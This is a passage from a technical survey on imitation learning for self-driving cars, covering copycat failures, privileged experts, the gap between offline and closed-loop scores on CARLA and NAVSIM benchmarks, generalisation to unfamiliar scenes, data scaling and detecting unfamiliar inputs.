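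Researchers disagree about the cause. According to the same paper, one earlier work attributed the problem to distribution shift caused by feedback rather than to causal confusion. The two explanations are compatible, because the dashboard light is a reliable clue while the expert drives and becomes misleading only when the policy's own actions control it. Both explanations imply that labels from the policy's own rollouts should help, because those rollouts include moments when repeating the last action is wrong.

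Stalling still occurs in current systems. Gao and colleagues found in 2026 that the unmodified openpilot model often stalled in HUGSIM, a simulator built from real recordings, and completed 22 per cent of its route on average. After their training, which included the policy's own rollouts from a different simulator, it completed 54 per cent. They don't describe this as the inertia problem, and the original model also had no route input, so copying is only one possible cause.

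### An expert who sees more than the learner

Suppose a car passes a parked lorry in 100 recordings, and in 5 of them a pedestrian is hidden behind it. A privileged expert reads the pedestrian's position from the simulator, so it brakes fully in those 5 cases and drives past at full speed in the other 95. All 100 scenes look the same to the learner's camera. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 5 per cent of full braking, which is too weak to save the pedestrian and unnecessary when there isn't one. A careful driver who couldn't see behind the lorry would slow down every time, but the expert never demonstrates this.

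The learner might also rely on some detail that happened to appear in the 5 braking cases, such as the colour of the lorry. More recordings would average out such coincidences, but the learner would still have to guess. DAgger doesn't solve the problem either if the expert keeps using hidden information to label the learner's own drives.

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, a paper presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, measured how much this matters in CARLA. They modified PDM-Lite, the usual expert, to use only information that the learner could plausibly obtain:

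- It ignores road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view, taking account of weather and time of day.
- It drives no faster than nearby traffic, because the learner often can't see a speed limit sign.
- It brakes for visible hazards nearby, instead of relying on exact speeds to calculate that it will just miss them.
- It slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when turning across their path.

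They then trained the same network, TransFuser, on the same amount of data from each expert. The driving score, out of 100, is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. Replacing PDM-Lite with the new expert raised the network's score from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, whose routes are about 2 kilometres long, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on the much shorter routes of Bench2Drive. Both experts scored 73 on Longest6 v2 and supplied the same amount of data, so the improvement came from demonstrations that were easier to imitate.

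### When the route becomes a shortcut

The expert also knew its full route, while the learner received only one target point ahead. This point prevents averaging at intersections, but the network also learned a wrong lesson from it. In the recordings the car is always on its route, so steering towards the target is nearly always right, and the network learned to do so regardless of the surroundings. If the point lay in the next lane, the car swerved towards it without regard for traffic. If it lay behind the car, as can happen on a roundabout, the network planned an unusable path.

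Nguyen and colleagues removed a late processing stage that gave the target point too much influence, and combined the point with the rest of the scene earlier in the network. This raised the Longest6 v2 score from 34.1 to 40.7. Supplying the previous, current and next target points raised it to 42.1, a gain small enough to be due to chance, although the Bench2Drive score also rose, from 87.3 to 89.3. With these changes, however, the car left its route more often, because the old network's tendency to steer toward the target had also brought the car back after it drifted off course.

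With more data, a larger image network, and laser and radar sensors, the final system scored 62 on Longest6 v2. It completed 86.8 per cent of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, compared with 96.6 per cent for the expert. On a harder set of routes averaging 12 kilometres, it scored 14.7 on a related measure, while PDM-Lite scored 58.5, even though the system's training data included the town where those routes are. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to compounding error, which their method does not address.

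They leave open whether the same approach would help with human demonstrations. A human driver can look over a shoulder, hear a siren or remember a cyclist now hidden behind a van, and engineers can't remove these abilities the way they can restrict a program's inputs. DAVE's team came close to doing so in 2004 by having the operator steer using the picture from one of the truck's cameras.

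## Do good test scores mean safe driving?

The cheapest and safest way to test a network is to compare its output with recorded human driving, but the resulting score poorly predicts how well the network will drive.

### Equal errors, unequal driving

Suppose two networks each predict the steering for 1,000 recorded frames, taken ten times a second from a car travelling at 20 metres per second. The first network's predicted curvature is wrong by 0.0005 per metre in every frame, alternately to the left and to the right. The second matches the driver exactly in 990 frames, but is wrong by 0.005 per metre, always in the same direction, in ten consecutive frames at the start of a bend. Both have the same mean squared error, $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$. On the road, the first network's errors nearly cancel, and the car drifts by about a centimetre a second, which is easy to correct. The second network's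 errors put the car a metre off course within one second and leave it pointing almost 6 degrees away from the correct heading.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how closely prediction error correlates with driving performance. They trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator, varying the amount of data from 12 minutes to 80 hours, along with network depth, loss function and other settings. The simulator's expert controlled the speed. Each test consisted of 25 drives, and the main results come from a town and weather that the networks had not trained on.

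Among the better half of the results, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of successful drives was only 0.39, which means that steering error accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in success. Two networks had the same error, 0.0066, in the new town, but one completed 4 per cent of its drives and the other 56 per cent.

Adding views from two side cameras to the test recordings raised the correlation to 0.77, probably because these views show whether a network can steer back from positions the expert avoided. Changing the measure helped less. Sorting the steering into left, straight and right, as DAVE's team had done for its frame score, gave a correlation of 0.65.

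That improvement did not last in harder tests. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared 82 variants of TransFuser on longer routes with dense traffic. The left-straight-right measure correlated at only 0.22 with driving performance, and no earlier measure did better than about 0.61. Their own measure, which gives more weight to errors in frames where the network is uncertain, reached 0.69. They tuned its weights, so the gain might be smaller for other networks.

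### Scoring well without a camera

Many developers have tested their networks on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded scenes lasting about 20 seconds each. The network predicts the car's path over the next three seconds, and its score is the average distance between this path and the human's. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, built a small network called Ego-MLP that receives no images at all. Its only inputs are the car's speed, acceleration and heading, and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and with VAD, another camera-based network:

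| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Paths that crossed the road's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| Ego-MLP, without a camera | 0.35 m | 2.9% |

Ego-MLP had the smallest distance error, but it left the road more often than the two camera-based networks. It could achieve such a low error because 73.9 per cent of the data shows straight driving, where continuing the current motion is usually right. As in the copycat problem, the car's motion shows what the human driver was already doing.

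Camera-based networks can rely on the same shortcut. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they halved the speed reading but left the images unchanged, it rose to 3.19 metres.

They also found that a system can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. UniAD has an optional final step that moves its path away from other road users. This step reduced predicted collisions from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent, but raised the share of paths crossing the road's edge from 1.7 to 7.8 per cent.

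An earlier camera-free network, described in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), had also matched camera-based networks on distance error. But in the closed-loop Bench2Drive test, it completed none of the 220 routes successfully, while VAD completed 15 per cent, according to results listed by Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024).

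### What 98 per cent autonomy means

Even a closed-loop test can produce a misleading number. For DAVE-2's simulated drives, Bojarski and colleagues calculated a percentage they called autonomy:

$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{6 \times \text{number of interventions}}{\text{elapsed time in seconds}}\right) \times 100$$

The formula counts six seconds for each intervention, the assumed time a person needs to take over, re-centre the car and restart the self-steering. A car that needs one intervention a minute is therefore 90 per cent autonomous. At 98 per cent, interventions take up 72 seconds of each hour, which means 12 interventions, or one every five minutes. Even at 99.9 per cent, the car needs one every 100 minutes.

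The formula counts six seconds for each takeover, whether the car was drifting over a lane marking on an empty road or heading for a lorry. It also assumes that somebody always takes over in time. The simulated test covered about three hours and 100 miles, far too little to estimate how often serious crashes would happen.

Bojarski and colleagues calculated their road figure of about 98 per cent differently, as the share of time the car steered itself, so it can't be converted into a number of interventions.

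### CARLA and its benchmarks

CARLA draws the car's surroundings with computer graphics. Many times a second, it renders what the car's sensors would record and passes this to the policy. CARLA then calculates the car's movement from the policy's output, moves the other road users, and renders the next images from the car's new position.

The tests have become harder since *CARLA* (2017) introduced the simulator. In the original tests, the car could ignore traffic lights and speed limits. Later benchmarks add *scenarios*, which are scripted hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road:

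| Benchmark | Routes | Typical length | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 25 drives for each task, town and set of weathers | Up to 770 m | No scripted scenarios |
| Longest6 | 36 | 1.5 km | Dense traffic and scripted scenarios |
| Leaderboard 2.0, public validation routes | 20 | 12.4 km | About 100 scenarios per route |
| Bench2Drive | 220 | 150 m | One scenario per route |
| Longest6 v2 | 36 | 1 to 2 km | 5 to 21 scenarios per route |

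The details of Longest6 v2 come from *CLEAR* (2026). According to *BLUE* (2026), Bench2Drive covers 44 types of scenario, which test merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs.

The main result in the later benchmarks is the driving score:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i P_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of routes and $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completed. The penalty factor $P_i$ starts at 1, and each infraction, such as a collision or running a red light, multiplies it by a number below 1. If that number were 0.6 for every infraction, a car that finished a route with two infractions would score $100 \times 0.6^2 = 36$. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes with a perfect driving score.

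Because the penalties multiply, the score depends heavily on route length. Suppose a car always reaches its destination but commits infractions at random, on average one per kilometre. If each infraction multiplies the score by the same factor of 0.6, the car's expected score is 94 on routes of 150 metres, 55 on routes of 1.5 kilometres and less than 1 on routes of 12 kilometres.

Zimmerlin and colleagues point out that on long routes, a car may score higher by stopping early. A car that finishes a route with ten evenly spaced infractions scores $100 \times 0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6 points. If it stops after a fifth of the route, it has only two infractions and scores $20 \times 0.6^2 = 7.2$. They proposed a change to the score to remove this incentive.

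### The scores in late 2026

The strongest results on Bench2Drive are now close to those of a privileged expert, but the gap is wider on longer routes. The figures for LEAD come from Nguyen and colleagues, and the others from Zhong and colleagues:

| System | Bench2Drive success rate | Longest6 v2 driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 16% | 5 |
| HiP-AD | 69% | 7 |
| SimLingo | 67% | 22 |
| RoG-DAgger | 73% | 45 |
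| LEAD | 87% | 62 |
| PDM-Lite, a privileged expert | 92% | 73 |

HiP-AD, a camera-based network from 2025, does slightly better than SimLingo on the short routes but far worse on the long ones, where it covers only 56 per cent of the distance on average. A developer who looked only at Bench2Drive results would not see how poorly it does on long routes.

Bench2Drive is also easier because its test routes run through towns that appear in the training data. For this reason, *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes it as more of a "training" benchmark than a test of driving in new places. TransFuser++, an improved version of TransFuser, had a driving score of 84 on Bench2Drive in 2024, but it scored 5.6 on Leaderboard 2.0's long, secret routes and still placed second.

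Published scores for the same network can differ too. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) gives UniAD a driving score of 38.7, compared with 45.8 in earlier tables. It gives ThinkTwice, another camera-based network, 52.8, compared with 62.4. Its figures for SimLingo and HiP-AD match the earlier ones to two decimal places, which suggests that the researchers copied them instead of running those networks again. If so, differences in testing may explain part of the gap between older and newer systems in its table.

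The same paper offers evidence that poor perception is not the main problem, at least for one planner. PLUTO's driving score was only 64.7 even when it was given the true positions of roads and vehicles. The score fell only slightly, to 61.4, when PLUTO instead used features that VAD had extracted from camera images.

Some of the remaining failures are basic. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe TransFuser++ moving into the oncoming lane to pass roadworks. Once the traffic cones had left the camera's view, it often stayed in that lane and hit oncoming traffic, although its laser scanner still detected the cones. It also turned left at green lights in front of oncoming cars.

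### Scenes rebuilt from real recordings

CARLA's graphics don't look much like a real street, so several newer tests start from real recordings. In NAVSIM, the network plans one path from real images. Software then simulates the next few seconds as seen from above and scores the path for collisions and progress. The network receives no new images during the simulation, so it never has to correct its own mistakes. *Pseudo-simulation*, which came with NAVSIM's second version, adds images rendered in advance from nearby positions and gives the most weight to those closest to where the network's path would have led.

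AlpaSim, HUGSIM and a newer test called Odyssey go further and render new images wherever the policy drives. Gao and colleagues ran the same networks on all four tests. Higher is better in every column, but the scales differ:

| Network | NAVSIM | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
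| TransFuser, retrained in AlpaSim | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |

The two networks with the lowest NAVSIM scores did best on AlpaSim and Odyssey. They had an advantage on AlpaSim because they had trained on its rendered images. The other three failed in at least half the scenes there, but Gao and colleagues caution that those failures reflect the unfamiliar images as much as the planners. Odyssey didn't test the networks on equal terms either, because TransFuser received points from the recorded route and Lao Siji's training recordings overlap with 68 of the 100 routes. On HUGSIM, where neither had trained, both were level with WA-JEPA. Five networks are too few to establish a rule, but a high NAVSIM score doesn't guarantee good closed-loop driving.

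In the AlpaSim challenge's own ranking, on scenes that Lao Siji's developers had not used while building it, an earlier version came third.

Lao Siji's main weakness is still turning at junctions. Less than a fifth of the developers' 433 test scenes include turns, but those scenes account for half of the lost score. Over three training runs, Lao Siji caused 44 front collisions. Ten were in left turns, nine of them with crossing or oncoming traffic, and twelve were in right turns, seven of them with stationary vehicles. In 31 of the 35 collisions where the researchers could compare the timing, Lao Siji was ahead of the human driver, typically by two seconds, which is consistent with a policy that goes when a person would have waited.

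### Traffic that doesn't react

In AlpaSim, a drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres or more from its route. Otherwise the score depends on progress, with full marks for covering 80 per cent of the distance the human driver covered. Traffic lights don't affect the score, so a car can run a red light without a penalty.

A car that stops correctly at a light can also be penalised if it sets off later than the human did, because the replayed vehicle behind may drive into it. Gao and colleagues tried making the car stop exactly where the human had and wait exactly as long, and found no clear gain in the score, so a test like this gives developers little reason to train a car to wait carefully.

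Collision scores can also favour a car that barely moves. On HUGSIM, the original openpilot model had the best collision score of the networks Gao and colleagues compared, partly because it stalled so often.

The software around the network also affects the score. Hand-written rules largely control Lao Siji's speed. When the researchers passed its planned path straight to the simulator's controller, its score fell from 0.908 to 0.785, about the same as the retrained TransFuser's, and the car spun in 32 scenes.

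### Chance and hidden habits

Two training runs with identical settings can produce networks that drive quite differently, because training starts from random weights. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained TransFuser three times and got an average driving score of 39, with a standard deviation of 9. They also tested the published TransFuser three times on Longest6, and its scores had a standard deviation of 6 even without retraining. A lead of five points in one run is therefore weak evidence that a new method works.

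They also investigated why networks trained only on recorded driving stayed on their routes so well in CARLA. The networks received target points in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart. With these points, TransFuser completed an average of 84 per cent of the route's distance and never strayed far from the route. With only commands such as "turn right", it completed 56 per cent and strayed 0.86 times per kilometre.

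The reason was that the car steered towards target points, a habit that Nguyen and colleagues later tried to remove. When Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane, this habit brought it back to the centre, so its apparent skill at recovery depended on exact map positions, which a real car may not have. The habit also made the car cut the corner into the oncoming lane when the next point was beyond a bend. Changing how the network combined its image features and adding off-centre views to the training data reduced collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.10 per kilometre.

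TransFuser also averaged speeds when it was uncertain. The expert always aimed for 29, 18, 7 or 0 kilometres per hour, but TransFuser's path could imply any speed in between. This averaging helped by slowing the car down. When the researchers made the network pick the most likely of the four speeds, collisions with vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. Averaging the four speeds, weighted by their probabilities, brought the rate down to 0.83. Part of TransFuser's apparent skill at avoiding collisions therefore came from an output format that let it average speeds.

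Zimmerlin and colleagues also had to deal with an expert, PDM-Lite, that sees more than the learner. It slowed down for pedestrians who were still hidden behind parked cars, so the researchers changed it to brake later and more sharply, when the pedestrian was in plain view. The expert hit no more pedestrians than before, but networks trained on its new driving hit about a quarter as many as those trained on the old.

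### A small network in an empty town

The situations that demonstrations cover can affect how a policy drives, as *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) shows on a small scale. An early version of its policy learned from about seven minutes of manual driving. It could follow the road, but about one drive in ten ended in a collision, and the failures clustered in situations with little training data.

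Kieto then wrote a program to collect demonstrations more evenly. It goes through every starting point on the map, works out whether a car can turn left, turn right or go straight at the next junction, and lets CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds. It keeps a recording only if the autopilot performed one of these manoeuvres and more examples of it are needed. Each drive starts up to 25 centimetres to one side and up to 3 degrees off course.

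A network of 1.36 million parameters trained on 3.3 hours of these recordings drove for hours without a collision, including on new routes. It also drove in a town that was not in its training data, and sometimes returned to the road after leaving it, although the recordings contained no examples of such large errors. Straight driving still made up 89 per cent of the training data, because a car spends most of a 30-second recording approaching or leaving a junction.

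These are Kieto's own observations, not logged test results, and the roads were empty. The later policy also had far more data than the first, so better coverage may not be the only reason it improved. The later policy also received points along the lane from CARLA's map, calculated from the car's true position, and markers for these points were visible in its camera images. Its success in the new town may have come more from the map than from what it had learned about how roads look.

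## What happens on roads and in scenes absent from the training data?

Even a policy that never drifts from its lane will eventually encounter a town, a snowstorm or an obstacle that nobody recorded. Training on shifted images and rollouts does little to prepare it for these unfamiliar scenes.

### New towns and new weather

The experiments that introduced the CARLA simulator in 2017 measured how much a new town matters. An imitation network learned from driving in one town under four kinds of weather. It then attempted routes with traffic in that town and a new one, under the same weather and under two new kinds. The table gives the share of drives it completed, alongside a modular system whose perception network had also learned from the first town:

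| Test conditions | Imitation network | Modular system |
|---|---|---|
| Training town, training weather | 83% | 77% |
| Training town, new weather | 82% | 89% |
| New town, training weather | 38% | 24% |
| New town, new weather | 42% | 44% |

The imitation network's success rate barely changed in new weather but fell by more than half in the new town. A likely reason is that the training data covered four kinds of weather but only one town. The modular system also did much worse in the new town, so the problem is not limited to end-to-end learning.

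Policies trained by reinforcement learning can also fail on unfamiliar roads. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three reinforcement-learning methods trained in one CARLA town completed on average 14.3, 6.8 and 5.8 per cent of their drives in four other towns. The method with the lowest success rate collided at an average of 4.9 kilometres per hour, compared with about 11 for the other two. The paper attributes this to the method's reasoning about risk, but a policy that drove more slowly would also collide at lower speeds.

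### Altered images

Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *DeepTest*, looked for similar weaknesses without driving at all. They took recorded road images and changed the brightness or contrast, blurred them, added artificial rain or fog, or shifted, rotated and sheared them. Small changes like these should leave the correct steering nearly the same, so nobody had to label the new images. The researchers counted an error whenever

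$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_i')^2 > \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the human's steering angle for the original image, $\theta_i'$ is the network's angle for the altered copy, MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images, and $\lambda$ sets the tolerance. They found thousands of errors in three networks that had done well in a public steering competition. The count depends on $\lambda$, and one wrong frame may be harmless if the next is right. But rain and fog last for many frames, so the errors could add up.

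Other researchers have misled steering networks deliberately, with markings on the road that a human driver would ignore.

A change in the camera's position can cause a steady error. If the bracket slips and the camera points one degree further left than in training, the centre of the lane 20 metres ahead appears about 35 centimetres too far to the right. A network that steers for that point will settle 35 centimetres right of centre, using two-fifths of the room that a 1.8-metre car has on that side of a 3.5-metre lane. Rotated training images like DAVE-2's don't help, because they teach the network to treat such a view as a sign that the car is pointing the wrong way.

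Current networks are sensitive to damaged images, some much more than others. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared *vision-language-action models*, which build a driving policy on a network already trained on large collections of images and text. It tested the models on NAVSIM, where the top score is 100. Halving the brightness lowered ReCogDrive-2B's score only from 90.7 to 90.2, but AutoVLA's fell from 89.5 to 80.4. Artificial snow reversed the order of 17 of the 55 pairs of models, so a developer can't choose the most robust model by its score on clean images.

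Training on damaged images helps with the kinds of damage included. In open-loop tests, when Fu and colleagues added blurred and darkened copies to the imitation training of one planner, its average loss of points on such images fell from 2.20 to 0.38, and it did no worse on clean ones. In the same kind of test, the planner also coped better with motion blur, which is similar to the blur it had trained on, but hardly any better with noise or heavy compression.

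### Familiar roads with one thing changed

When a car fails in a new town, researchers can't easily tell which difference caused the failure. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) avoids this problem by using 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The routes in each pair have the same location, road layout and traffic conditions, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The changes cover 17 new types of scenario, which developers are not allowed to train on.

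A privileged expert, extended to handle the new situations, completed 97 per cent of the standard routes and 95 per cent of the changed ones, so the changed routes are not much harder in themselves. All seven learned systems did clearly worse:

| System | Success, standard routes | Success, changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 20% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24% |
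| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 12% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 20% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 31% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 32% |

PlanT 2.0 had the largest fall even though it reads the true positions of objects from the simulator. Poor perception therefore can't be the whole explanation.

A newer camera-based system, BevAD, does better but still falls from 83.3 to 68.7 per cent, according to *AutoAgent0* (2026).

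The size of the fall depends heavily on what the change requires of the car. The next table covers the four systems with the best results on the standard routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. It uses the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, which is low if either one is low:

| What the car has to do | Example | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Behave in a new way | Stop because lorries or hay bales block the whole road | 54% |
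| Steer around something unfamiliar | Pass roadworks that lack the usual warning sign | 34% |
| Slow or stop for something unfamiliar | Brake for a deer instead of a pedestrian | 7% |
| Ignore something irrelevant | Drive past roadworks in the next lane | Small |

The individual failures suggest that the networks had learned cues specific to CARLA rather than a general idea of a blocked road. When the traffic cones were removed from a roadworks site, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0, although the site still blocked the lane. TransFuser++ depended on the warning sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was removed. In another test, a large wall stood across the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road, and all four systems' scores fell from nearly perfect to zero. TransFuser++ hit the wall even though it has a laser scanner, which measures the distance to a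 surface regardless of what is printed on it.

These tests use simulated graphics, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the numbers apply to real roads. The results are strong evidence that high scores on standard CARLA tests partly reflect familiarity with CARLA's scenarios.

Fail2Drive measures performance on unseen scenes only while its scenes remain new to developers. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added hand-designed driving skills around existing networks, then revised those skills using records of drives on Fail2Drive, so the finished system's Fail2Drive score no longer tests it on unseen scenes. They therefore kept a different benchmark, Longest6, out of development entirely.

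### Does more driving data help?

More data should make fewer scenes unfamiliar. At NVIDIA, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained networks on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. Their group included Bojarski and Muller, who had worked on DAVE-2. The test recordings came from regions absent from the training data. The error in the predicted position three seconds ahead closely followed the curve

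$$E(x) = 0.543 + 1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

where $x$ is the number of hours and $E$ is the error as a fraction of its value at 16 hours. The curve gives 0.69 at 256 hours and 0.58 at 8,192. It can never fall below 0.543, so even unlimited data of the same kind would reduce the final error by only about 7 per cent. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5 per cent improvement about 273,000. The limit belongs to this network as well as to the data: a larger one reached the same error with about 3,000 hours.

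The closed-loop results levelled off much sooner. On two simulated motorway routes with little traffic, the average distance before the car left the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, when it was about one kilometre. It did not improve with 32 times as much data, a larger planning network, or training images altered to narrow the gap between real and simulated pictures. The researchers suspect that compounding error caused the plateau. If so, the plateau is stronger evidence about behaviour cloning than about driving on unfamiliar roads.

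Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, using up to 4 million recorded examples, or about 30,000 hours. The network's open-loop error fell in proportion to $X^{-0.188}$, where $X$ is the number of examples, so doubling the data reduced it by about 12 per cent. When the network drove in 100 rebuilt scenes, its safety score rose quickly at first, but the rise slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples.

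Choosing training data selectively was more efficient than adding more of every kind. Zheng and colleagues picked two rare types of situation that the network handled badly and doubled the training examples of each, while keeping the total amount of data the same. The error in those situations fell by 9.7 to 16.9 per cent, about as much as the average error falls when the whole collection doubles. Quadrupling the examples cut the error by 22.8 to 32.9 per cent. These gains were also measured open-loop, and achieving them requires developers to know which situations are missing.

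Xu and colleagues summarise several methods of choosing data in one score for a scene $s$:

$$V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s) + w_d D(s)$$

$R$ measures a scene's danger, $U$ the network's uncertainty, and $D$ the scene's distance from the existing training data. The weights $w$ set how much each counts. It makes sense to measure the three separately because a scene can be high on one and low on the others. The score also has to change as the network learns, since a scene becomes less useful once the network can handle it.

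A simulator can also supply missing scenes. *DriveZero* (2026) added simulated unusual scenes to its training data, and the resulting network had the best results of the systems the paper compared on HUGSIM, where the network had not trained.

Waymo's results give more support to scaling. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of human driving and increased network size and the amount of data together. In closed-loop simulation, the number of failures kept falling as training computation grew, roughly following a power law with a constant floor. A failure meant causing a collision, or making much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

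Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no link between open-loop and closed-loop results because they compared networks with different designs. That can't explain NVIDIA's plateau, since Naumann and colleagues also kept the design fixed while adding data. Other differences between the two studies might explain it. Waymo's network received the positions of roads and vehicles from a perception system, not images, so new lighting or an unfamiliar object would affect it only through that system. It also sampled 128 possible paths at every step and chose one that was close to the others and still made progress. The test scenes were selected for interest and variety, not for how much they differed from the training data. Waymo's study is therefore good evidence that scale improves planning, but weaker evidence that scale prepares a camera-based network for scenes it has never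 seen.

### Do vision-language models generalise better?

The internet images used to train a network probably include deer, hay bales and overturned lorries, even if no driving recording does. This is the main reason to expect a vision-language-action model to handle unfamiliar scenes better.

Some results fit that expectation. When Gerstenecker and colleagues altered the roadworks, SimLingo, which uses a vision-language model, lost 26 per cent of its score, while TransFuser++ lost all of it. Orion, which also uses a language model, had the smallest relative fall in success of the seven systems, though it started from a low level. A larger model may also help. In tests by Fu and colleagues on blurred and darkened images, an 8-billion-parameter version of ReCogDrive lost an average of 1.09 points, compared with 1.94 for the released 2-billion-parameter version. The two versions also differed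 in their imitation training, so size may not explain the whole difference.

But SimLingo's overall success on Fail2Drive fell by 31 per cent, more than that of any other camera-based system in the test. It did worst with pedestrians walking along the lane ahead, colliding in 87 per cent of those drives. The text it generated often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there, apparently because it had been trained to describe following vehicles. BevAD, which trains without language labels, completed 69 per cent of the changed routes, compared with 55 per cent for SimLingo.

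Generating text while driving has mixed effects even on familiar routes. *BLUE* compared SimLingo with and without text generation on Bench2Drive, over repeated runs. The text improved driving on 14.5 per cent of routes, made it worse on 23.6 per cent, and had no clear effect on the rest. The success rate rose from 67 to 76 per cent when a small added network turned on text generation only when it was likely to help. This is evidence against always generating text, but not against pretraining on images and text, because SimLingo used its pretrained network either way.

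The evidence so far suggests that pretraining helps a network recognise things that look different from those in its training data, but not that it helps the network choose what to do in a new situation. The systems compared here differ in many ways besides pretraining, so a proper test would train the same driving network with and without it and run both versions on changed routes.

### Judging familiarity by reconstruction

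Since training can't cover every situation, it would help to detect when a network meets an unfamiliar one. In the early 1990s, Pomerleau gave ALVINN a way to do this, described in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*. He added 960 output units, one for each pixel of the input image, and trained the network to reproduce that image as well as steer. The image had to pass through a few hidden units, which could encode only features common in the training images, such as road edges in their usual places. The network could therefore reproduce a familiar road well, but not a fork or a road with an extra lane.

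The program measured the match between the input image $I$ and the redrawn image $R$ by their correlation:

$$\rho(I,R) = \frac{\overline{IR} - \bar{I}\,\bar{R}}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R}$$

A bar denotes an average over all pixels, $\overline{IR}$ is the average product of matching pixels, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the pixel values. A perfect match gives 1. A redrawn image that is half as bright everywhere also gives 1, so an overall change in brightness doesn't count as unfamiliar.

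Pomerleau tested a network trained on one-lane roads on a quarter-mile stretch where a one-lane road became a two-lane street. The reconstruction error, $1 - \rho$, rose and fell with the steering error (correlation 0.92). The van then slowed down when the reconstruction error was high and used it to choose between networks trained for different roads. With several networks running at once, the van drove on one-lane, two-lane and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

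Pomerleau explains that the method worked because the network was small and its training narrow. A large network trained on varied driving may reconstruct an unfamiliar scene accurately and still steer badly in it. The score also weights all pixels equally, so a small child at the edge of the road can affect it less than an unusual pattern of shadows that may not matter.

### Ensembles and cautious planning

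Another sign of unfamiliarity is disagreement within an ensemble, which EnsembleDAgger used to decide when a learner could act. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, also used it to choose the path. In their method, robust imitative planning, each network $k$ estimates the probability $q_k(y \mid x)$ that an expert who saw the scene $x$ would drive the path $y$. The most cautious version picks

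$$y^* = \arg\max_y \min_k \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

This is the path whose lowest score from any network is as high as possible. Suppose three networks score two paths at an unfamiliar roundabout (the numbers are invented):

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | −1 | −1 | −7 | −3 | −7 |
| Slow down and follow the curve | −4 | −3.5 | −4.5 | −4 | −4.5 |

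Driving straight ahead has the best average score, but the cautious rule excludes it because one network scores it as very unlike expert driving. The variance of the scores, which is 8 for the first path and about 0.2 for the second, also serves as a warning. When the variance is too high, an extended version of the method prompts a human driver to choose what to do and learns from the response.

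Filos and colleagues tested the method on CARLA roads unlike those in training, including roundabouts and hills, and report that it could detect and recover from some of the shifts. But all the networks learn from the same recordings, so they can make the same mistakes. Four quite different systems drove into Fail2Drive's wall, so an ensemble of similar networks might well agree on driving into it.

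Any alarm also needs a threshold. One common method, conformal calibration, sets it using familiar scenes held back from training. If 999 such scenes are ranked from least to most unfamiliar in how they appear to the system, a threshold at the 990th gives a false alarm in at most about 1 per cent of new scenes of the same type. The method does not show how many unfamiliar scenes the alarm will miss.

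### Predicting failure instead of unfamiliarity

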